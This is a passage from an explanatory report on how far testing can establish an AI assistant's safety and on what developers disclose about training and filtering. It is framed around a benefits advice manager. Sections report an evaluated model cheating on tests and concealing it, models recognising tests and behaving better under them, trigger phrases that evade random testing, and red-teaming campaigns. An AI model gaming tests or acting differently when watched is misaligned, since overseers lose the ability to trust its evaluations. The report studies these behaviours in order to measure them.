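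A developer's published failure rate of 0% may not mean that there were no failures. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that 2 failures in 500 trials also round to 0%, so a reader needs the number of trials and the rounding rule to know whether there were any failures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

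### The argument from aircraft

Engineers met this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would fail on average once every 10 billion hours or so, which means a tester running one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

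Repeated testing and repair doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, six repairs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing faults improves a system's reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove faults that rarely caused any. In the testing of one military-style command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it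 hasn't is another long run without failures. A developer that retrains a model after finding a harmful answer likewise needs a new run of tests, because the harmless answers it collected earlier came from a different model.

They also give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a program and has watched it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

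*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. If the manager counts answers instead of hours, her 400 error-free answers give a 1.3% chance (400/30,400) that the next 30,000 will all be error-free.

#### Prior evidence and gradual release

Few people start with no opinion, and the standard reply is that other evidence, such as a supplier's record, can make up for a short test. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a record adds less than one might hope. If eight earlier products all met their targets, a similar ninth product has a 90% chance of meeting its own, or (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), which is far from the confidence an aircraft needs.

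Evidence that a program has no fault of a certain kind is more powerful. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that the assistant's software can never mix up two clients' addresses, and thinks that if it can, it will do so once in 1,000 answers. After 3,000 clean answers, the chance that the fault exists falls from 10% to about 0.5%, so she can be 99.5% sure that it will never happen, however long she uses the product. The rule of three alone would still allow 30 cases a year. (If the fault would show only once in 100,000 answers, the same test would barely move her from 10%.)

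Gradual release adds to the evidence from testing. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type of aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million flights. But at first the regulator only needs confidence in a small fleet for perhaps six months. If those months pass without failures, they become evidence for trusting a larger fleet. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since worked out a formal version of this approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping.

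*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts that some systems could start under looser requirements, but argues that this should be treated openly as a decision about acceptable risk. It still holds that some requirements go beyond what anyone could demonstrate before use.

The argument from absence of faults works poorly for language models. A model assigns some probability to nearly every possible continuation of a text, so it's hard to be 90% sure that it will never write a given kind of harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers collected 10,000 varied answers to each request, at least one was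 harmful for 74% of the requests.

Another model judged those answers, which may have inflated the figure. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Still, one refusal does not prove that a model will always refuse.

Gradual release carries over much better. Three of the manager's advisers could use the assistant for a month before the other nine do. This works only if somebody would notice a failure, because a misdirected address that nobody reports would count as a success.

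### Better ways to look

Flight software has to handle ten or more inputs every second, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of an assistant at once and collect a year's answers in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, calculating that a system with one input a day could meet their standard after 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But they added that somebody must also decide whether each output is right. Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 2011, when computing had become much cheaper, that once a tester can run enough tests, the main doubts are about the test setup and the grading.

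Testers can also make rare failures easier to find. Angell and colleagues altered the inner workings of a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With about 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000, which would otherwise have taken 10 to 20 times as many. The manager can't do this because she has only *black-box access*, meaning she can send inputs and read outputs but can't inspect or alter the model.

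Another approach is to use a small test to forecast the results of a larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer and found that the worst prompts followed a regular pattern. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the researchers assume it will shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce a harmful answer about once in 60 tries.

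In one study that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Even such coarse forecasts could warn a developer about a problem that a small trial had missed. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source.

The manager may also worry about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. Eight of the 12 errors in her test concerned recent separations. Suppose the other four were all of different kinds. An estimate named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of answers. Here it gives a chance of 4/400, or 1%, that the next answer will contain an error of a new kind.

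*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper bound on the same chance. Unlike ordinary intervals, the bound stays valid even if the tester recalculates it after every answer and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. On records of real coding sessions with AI agents, it was tighter than a simpler bound based on the classic estimate. It still requires test questions that resemble those asked in real use, or knowledge of how the two sets differ.

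A few attempts by skilled attackers can reveal more than thousands of prompts from a fixed list. In an illustration by Kaur, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to give equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The campaign counts as a single trial even if it includes 100 messages, because each message builds on the last.

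But testers need evidence for the 90%. They can measure it by running the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous, much as the manager planted errors to check her graders. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes the result.

### Questions unlike the real ones

All these bounds apply only to questions like those in the test. If people ask different questions in real use, even a million test answers without a failure may be little evidence of how the system will perform, because the failures could all be on questions that the test left out. The bounds also don't cover an attacker who chooses questions to make the system fail. A system that fails only when a message contains one particular phrase would pass almost any random test, but anyone who knew the phrase could make it fail every time.

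A tester can compare the test questions with real ones to look for a mismatch. Kaur did this for two popular sets of harmful requests and 9,089 real messages from chatbot users, measuring similarity by shared wording and giving common words less weight. The harmful requests had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.06 to the real messages. Results on these two sets are therefore weak evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary use. The sets were meant to resemble real attacks and may do so more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

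Developers have a better source of realistic questions in the conversations people had with their previous models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes having a new model write the replies in such conversations to predict how often it will misbehave after release. Across 60 comparisons involving GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 predictions without seeing the outcomes.

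A high correlation can hide sizeable errors, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the simulation's predictions with the assumption that the old model's rate will continue. The simulation was closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 cases where that rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 cases where it changed less. It seems most useful for spotting large changes, which are also the ones a developer would most want to know about before release.

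The manager drew her test questions from the service's log, so they matched real enquiries at the time, but they may not match for long. Once advisers have an assistant, they may start asking it to draft appeals or work out payments, which they never asked their colleagues to do. A few weeks after launch, she could sort 200 new questions by topic and compare the shares with those in the test. If requests for letters have risen from 2% of questions to 30%, she needs to test how well the assistant writes them.

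### Questions the model has already seen

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It is useful for an assistant to remember facts such as the right savings limit, but a test is meant to measure how well a model would answer thousands of other questions, and a model that has memorised the test questions will do worse on the rest. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but 30% of the test was in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 79%.

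The most direct check is to search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the test. Only someone with access to that data can do this, so outsiders depend on what the developer discloses about overlap. The search can also miss translated or reworded questions.

Outsiders can write new questions of the same kind and compare a model's scores on the old and new sets. If a model gets 85% of 200 published questions right and 70% of 200 new ones, the 15-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder. Testing a few models released before the old questions were published helps to rule that out, because those models should score about the same on both sets if the sets are equally hard.

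Testers can check whether a model has memorised an old question by changing the names and numbers in it. A model that still gives the old answer has probably memorised the question. Testers can also give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. A model that completes an unusual question word for word has almost certainly seen it before, but one that can't may still have learned the answer.

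Keeping questions private, as *ConfidenceBench* did with its 200, prevents much of the problem. The manager's questions are private only until she runs the test, which sends all 400 to the supplier. If she uses an AI grader, she also sends the correct answers to its developer. She should check whether either contract allows training on customers' data, and keep 100 questions unused for the next version.

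### When a model cheats

An agent cheats on a test when it gets a better score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules, instead of doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

METR was estimating the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task an agent can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself can run. The tasks involved software, and METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic setup.

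| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, although it may never have tried, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, which is over five years of full-time work. This third estimate is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

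METR concluded that none of the three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities was robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, so it relied partly on the company whose model it was evaluating.

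Testers can read records of the agent's work, fix the faults it exploited and state the rules more clearly. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But testers can count only the cheating they detect, and any they miss will raise the score under all three methods. The manager should keep her answer key out of the assistant's reach, and decide before the test how she will count a right answer that the assistant got by breaking the rules.

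### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is probably being tested. Test questions often look different from real ones, with tidier wording or invented companies, and models are trained on a lot of text about AI testing. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

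Suppose a developer tests a model on 30,000 prompts and finds no failures, which would normally put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognised 90% of the prompts as tests and was always careful on those, only the other 3,000 answers show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 1,000. If it recognised all of them, the developer learns nothing about that behaviour. These figures assume the worst case, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently.

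The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. It warned that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

*System cards*, the reports that developers publish with new models, often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This probably underestimates it, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The count also doesn't show whether recognising the test changed the model's behaviour. Testers can check this by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing the results. Using real conversations, as in the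 deployment simulations, should also make a test harder to recognise.

A good test result can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see, because OpenAI had detected the behaviour and reported it. If a future model showed far less of this behaviour, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether a model was behaving better or hiding more, and a traditional test before release doesn't give them that access.

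That argument could make both good and bad behaviour seem to support the same suspicion. When test awareness is high, it's more reasonable to treat a clean result as weak evidence of safety than as evidence of danger. The risk is also smaller for the advice service than for a developer testing whether a model would deceive its makers, because an assistant that doesn't know this year's savings limit will get it wrong whether or not it recognises a test.

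### When experts disagree

Every test described so far assumes that somebody knows the right answers. But the *ground truth*, the set of answers a tester grades a system against, is sometimes a matter of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, where nobody can look up which of two ideas is better.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers shared that preference only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When a researcher held a preference with strong confidence after discussion, researchers outside the pair shared it 68% of the time.

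Baig and colleagues built the test from the clearest cases, keeping 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The test counted that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers.

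With only 92 pairs, the interval for the model runs from about 50% to 69%, so it may have done little better than guessing. The true uncertainty is larger because the same proposal can appear in up to ten pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders to reduce the effect.

The 77% limits what the test can show. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, and could score below a model that imitated them. Choosing clear cases makes the answers more dependable, but it makes the score a weaker measure of performance on close calls, where advice would be most useful. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the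 models had too little chance to think. The ten-minute figure is right, and a considered opinion might well have been different.

Most benefits questions have an official answer, but some of the manager's questions don't. Two good advisers may disagree about whether a client should appeal, or whether a reply to a bereaved man was kind enough. If her graders agree on 97% of questions about rates and 75% of questions about appeals, she should report the two groups separately, because an "error rate" of 20% on appeals might be mostly disagreement between advisers.

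### What tests do establish

A test can refute a claim of safety. A single client's address in the wrong letter disproves the claim that a system "never reveals a client's details". Refuting a claim about a failure rate usually takes a few failures. A supplier might say that its product fails at most once in 1,000 answers, and the manager might find three failures in 400. If the supplier's claim were true, the chance of three or more failures would be below 1%. She needs to check that the failures are real and the questions are fair, but contamination, cheating and evaluation awareness mostly make a system look better than it is, so they are seldom the cause of a bad result.

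Tests can also give useful limits on the rate of common failures. Kaur gives the example of someone who thinks a system is equally likely to fail once in 100 answers or once in 200. After 520 clean, independent answers, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same answers bring the odds to only 1.3 to 1. Kaur adds that in the first case a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, which is true but slightly misleading. A system that fails once in 100 answers should fail about five times in 520, so even a single failure would favour the lower rate.

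The manager can therefore report something more exact than "we found no dangerous answers". She might write: "In March we put 400 questions from our enquiry log to this version of the assistant, with search on. Two advisers read every answer and found none that put a client's details in the wrong place. For questions like these, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1 answer in 130 does so." She would be wise to add that an adviser will check the address on every letter, since her staff may send thousands a year.

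## What developers disclose about training and filtering, and what it tells a user

The manager's test results apply to one version of the assistant, with one set of instructions and filters. She can see very little of what went into that version, but she can ask about it, and developers publish some of this information.

Suppose the manager's advisers notice that when a client under investigation for benefit fraud wants to know what the investigators may look at, the assistant writes two vague sentences and suggests a solicitor. The supplier explains that the product is "filtered for safety". "Filtering" can mean at least four different things, and the manager needs to know which one applies, because the supplier can change some of them in an afternoon and can't change others at all.

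### Four kinds of filtering

*Training-data filtering* happens before training. The developer removes duplicates, spam and illegal material, and keeps what it considers good text. If filtering removed the official page on investigators' powers, the model may have little information about them. A user would then see a vague or confidently wrong answer more often than a refusal. The simplest test is to paste the official page into the conversation and ask again. If the answer is now good, the model probably lacked the information.

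*Trained refusal* comes later, when the developer trains the model to favour some answers and decline others. For example, Anthropic says in a privacy notice that it trains Claude not to repeat personal data the model may have picked up by accident, even if a user asks for it. Users usually see a polite refusal in the model's own words, or more caveats than the question needs. This behaviour tends to persist across products that use the same model. An outsider can look for it by changing one detail of a question at a time, such as asking about a tax investigation instead of a benefits investigation.

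The *system prompt* can produce the same refusal in much the same words, so the answer alone won't show which of the two caused it. For example, the supplier may have added "do not discuss fraud investigations" after a complaint. Many developers sell direct access to their models, so a technical colleague could ask the same model the question outside the supplier's product, without the supplier's instructions. If the model answers fully there, the supplier's prompt or one of its filters probably caused the refusal.

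A *safeguard filter* often leaves more obvious signs because it is a separate program. The user may get the same stock message every time, or see the style change when another model takes over. In early 2025, users of the app from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, saw answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre begin to appear and then vanish, evidently because something other than the model removed them. A tester can also replace a word such as "fraud" with a milder one and see whether the block disappears.

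These tests give only clues. Pasting in an official page may also overcome a trained reluctance to answer, because it makes the request look legitimate. Direct access may have its own filters. Answers also vary from run to run, so the manager should ask each version of the question five or ten times before concluding anything.

Developers publish much more about how a model should behave than about its training data. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long sets of behaviour rules, and Anthropic also publishes system prompts, though the published ones are incomplete. A tester can turn each rule into a question. For example, it takes about a minute to test Anthropic's instruction to give no dose of children's medicine from memory. But the rules describe what the developer wants, and the model may not follow them.

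#### One model under two names

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. A virologist who asked both the same question might get a full answer from Mythos and none from Fable.

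A model's name doesn't determine its answers or its test scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that one well-known ranking scores the earlier Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems, including their substitute models.

Fable's safeguards would probably make no difference to answers about savings limits. But two suppliers could both advertise assistants "powered by Claude Fable 5.2" that work quite differently. One might search the official site, while the other is instructed to keep every answer under 50 words. The manager should therefore repeat her 400-question test if she changes supplier, even if the model stays the same.

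### When somebody changes the prompt

The best-known case of a changed system prompt concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about other subjects, including baseball. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the prompts for outsiders to review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

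This happened without any retraining, and a customer who had tested Grok on 13 May would have had no warning. The explanation comes from xAI, which only xAI could check, and there was no controlled comparison of the two prompts. It is still believable, given the timing and the strangeness of the replies.

People spotted the change because the replies were absurd. If the new instruction had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer. An advice service could have a similar problem if its supplier told the assistant to give shorter answers and it then stopped mentioning exceptions. To guard against this, the manager could have an adviser ask the same 30 questions every Monday and compare the answers with last week's. This would take perhaps half an hour and would catch large changes, though probably not a rise in the error rate from 3% to 5%.

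### Tests for political filtering

Some filtering serves a government or a political aim, and developers are unlikely to announce it. Researchers look for it by asking models from different countries the same questions.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about a wide range of political figures, using all six official languages of the United Nations. They counted "hard" censorship, meaning a refusal, an error message or a stock denial, separately from "soft" censorship, meaning an answer that left out or played down something important. They found some censorship in models from every region, mostly aimed at the developer's home audience. A model typically showed only one of the two kinds.

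A tester who counts only refusals will not notice when a model answers every question but leaves out awkward facts. Detecting omissions takes more work, because the tester needs a list of the facts a fair answer would include.

Governments also run such tests. The US institute NIST reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it compared them with. As a US agency, NIST has an interest in that result, and the ratio doesn't show how often the models repeat such narratives. Still, the academic study found a difference in the same direction.

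Neither result shows what caused the filtering. A model trained mostly on text that a government has censored would leave things out even if its developer had never told it to. Researchers can separate some of the causes if they can download the model and run it on their own computers. Any refusals that disappear came from the company's prompt or filter, while the rest come from the model itself.

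The manager could use a small version of this method. Suppose her supplier also sells to the government, and she wonders whether the assistant avoids criticising the benefits office. She writes 60 pairs of questions that differ only in their target, such as "How often does the benefits office get payments wrong?" and "How often do energy companies get bills wrong?" Two colleagues, who don't know what she suspects, mark each answer as frank or evasive. The assistant treats both targets alike in 47 pairs. In the other 13 it is evasive about only one target, and in 11 of those it is the benefits office. Thirteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time, so there is probably a real difference. It might still have an innocent cause, since energy companies may publish better figures on their mistakes.

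### Scoring the developers

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it.

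The team contacted 23 companies. Seven sent reports on their own practices, and the team compiled reports on six more from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two people separately scored each of the 1,300 items and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could respond to the draft scores with corrections and new information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the index, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to businesses. The best-known developers were in the middle, with Anthropic on 46, Google on 41, Amazon on 39, OpenAI on 35, DeepSeek on 32, Meta on 31 and Alibaba on 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. (In one passage the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the higher figures produce the published average.)

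The average score in 2024 was higher, at 58, and news coverage has often repeated the fall. The fall overstates how much disclosure changed, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several of the others stricter, and some companies were new. But the changes in method don't explain all of it. Of the nine companies in both editions, seven scored lower in 2025, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. For example, OpenAI no longer named the company whose computers it used, and AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data.

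The score also depends on how much effort a company puts into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of that gap may exist because more open companies are more willing to write reports, but a company that writes one also gets credit for facts that no outsider could have found.

The index measures disclosure, not quality. A developer that fully documented terrible data would score well. IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its models answer benefits questions better than Anthropic's, and the manager would be mistaken to choose a product by its rank.

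No newer edition seems to have appeared. In April 2026, Stanford's annual *AI Index* still reported the fall from 58 to 40, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The researchers scored models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old.

#### What counts as an answer

Three of the indicators cover training-data filtering, specifically which methods the developer uses to turn the data it collects into training data, what each method is for, and how the developer carries it out. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a detailed score sheet, gives the company no points for any of them. Anthropic had written that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification". The scorers objected to the word "including", which leaves it unclear whether the list is complete.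 Anthropic replied that information about the methods' purposes and how it carries them out was proprietary.

The score sheet also gives an example answer for each indicator. For processing methods, the imaginary developer lists six steps: removing leftover web-page code, removing duplicates, keeping only English text, removing images of child abuse, removing any overlap with test questions, and splitting the text into tokens. The list fits in one sentence and reveals little that a competitor could use, but a buyer with Spanish-speaking clients would know from it to choose a different system.

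None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions, although 12 published test scores. Without knowing the overlap, a buyer can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized answers.

Developers disclose more about their safety measures. Eight of the 13 listed the measures they add after the main training. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any evaluation of how well these measures work, and none published enough for an outsider to repeat it. The manager can therefore often find out that a safeguard exists, but seldom how many harmless questions it blocks.

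### Two laws on training data

Until recently, all of this was voluntary. California and the European Union now both require developers to publish something about their training data.

#### California

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a summary of the training data on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, any copyrighted or personal material, when the data was collected, the use of synthetic data (data generated by AI models), and whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. The law doesn't require a searchable list of works.

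California's disclosure requirement can also apply to companies that only adapt someone else's model. The law firm Goodwin (2026) advises any company that materially modifies a third party's model to check whether it is covered. If the manager's supplier has trained the model further on benefits guidance and sells the product in California, it may have to publish its own summary. That summary would be more relevant to her than OpenAI's.

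OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together in only a few paragraphs. Its only sentence on processing mentions "a variety of techniques" that improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic had also posted a summary by January. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes both companies' first filings as broad and generalised.

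AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. xAI is trying to have AB 2013 struck down, arguing that it compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the required disclosures are factual statements about a product that help consumers compare models.

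A district judge refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. One of them also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must keep publishing in the meantime. Its ruling will cover only the temporary suspension, so the constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins.

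#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a common minimum for disclosure. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models released earlier. The Commission could not penalise breaches until 2 August 2026.

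For months, the largest developers published nothing on the form. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI in March 2026. It assessed five summaries from other developers, and all passed except Microsoft's, for its Phi model. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, got top marks throughout. Apertus is a small public project, so difficulty is a poor excuse for a company worth hundreds of billions not to fill in the form properly.

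The threat of penalties seems to have worked, at least on timing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before penalties became possible, and its summary for the older GPT-5.2 is dated 30 July. Anthropic has published a summary for Claude Opus 5.5, which has yet to be graded on *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin. The tracker gives each summary two grades, and those so far include two D-pluses for DeepSeek-V4 and a D and an F for Phi-4.

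OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good example of a completed form. The seven-page summary is much more informative than the California one. Training used more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video. The sources include ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' privacy settings, and synthetic data from three earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says it may use keyword rules, comparison with digital fingerprints of known files, and other models to screen out illegal material.

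The manager can use some of this information. OpenAI stopped crawling the web for this model in about May 2026 and collected its last data no later than 6 August, so GPT-6 Astra will have to search for a benefit rate that changed in September. OpenAI may also train on what her staff type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, so she has good reason to check the settings before anyone enters a client's name.

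Other entries give little detail. In the entry for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists only kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources". The only outside dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI also describes filtering "for quality and safety" without saying what counts as either.

The two OpenAI documents are also hard to reconcile. The European one dates the crawled data from about March 2013, before OpenAI existed, while the California one says the company started collecting data in about 2018. Perhaps the earlier date is when somebody else first saved the pages, but neither document explains the difference.

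Even a developer's detailed list of training data may be incomplete. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge called the chance that this list was complete "rather fanciful", according to *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* (Atkins, 2026). Someone who reads a developer's summary on a website can't challenge it as the publishers could challenge Meta's list in court.

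### Would more disclosure help?

Wan and colleagues think that developers should disclose far more, and that laws may have to require it, because they don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. Their best evidence is the wide spread of scores, which suggests that companies in the same industry can choose how much to disclose. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But disclosure may be less risky for IBM, because it sells small open models to cautious businesses that value openness, and it faces less pressure to protect a lead in the most advanced models.

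Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that longer lists of what a dataset contains would achieve much, because they reveal little about why the material is there. Developers make many small decisions as they go along, and the published account presents these as an orderly process, with no sign that anyone could have chosen differently. For example, nobody outside the companies knows how they set the order in which their crawlers collect pages. Orr cites research showing that such decisions can favour older, well-linked English pages from institutions.

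This could matter a great deal for benefits advice. An old page on savings limits that hundreds of charities link to might well be collected many times, and the new page only once. Data "filtered for quality" could also lack current benefit rates, because a program that judges quality by how well a page reads could discard a table of numbers and keep a chatty blog post with last year's figures. In either case, a developer could truthfully list "government websites" among its sources. Orr's objection is strong, but it supports disclosing reasons as well as contents, and the index already gives points for disclosing the purpose of each processing step.

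Developers reply that some secrecy is legitimate. Google told the index team that details of its training data could help attackers poison it with false material, and that figures on computing power could help rivals reconstruct its methods. In court, xAI says that even a partial list of its sources could show competitors what to collect. In a January 2026 paper on auditing AI companies, Miles Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are properly confidential and take expertise to interpret, so publication alone can't settle whether a developer's claims are true. They propose having outside auditors examine the confidential material instead.

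Developers have a much stronger case for keeping some facts secret than others. A recipe for selecting data may be worth a lot of money, but it is hard to see what a rival would gain from learning that 4% of a test's questions had turned up in the training data, or how many harmless questions a safeguard filter blocks. Those are also the facts a buyer can use. The complete list of sources that copyright holders want would be of little help to the manager. Her own 400 questions are better evidence of whether the model learned the right benefits figure, because the model could have failed to learn it even if the official benefits page is on the list.

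Disclosure is most valuable to a user for things that are hard to test. No test she can run will reveal that the supplier plans to change the model next month, or that it keeps her clients' details for training, so she depends on being told.

### What to ask a vendor

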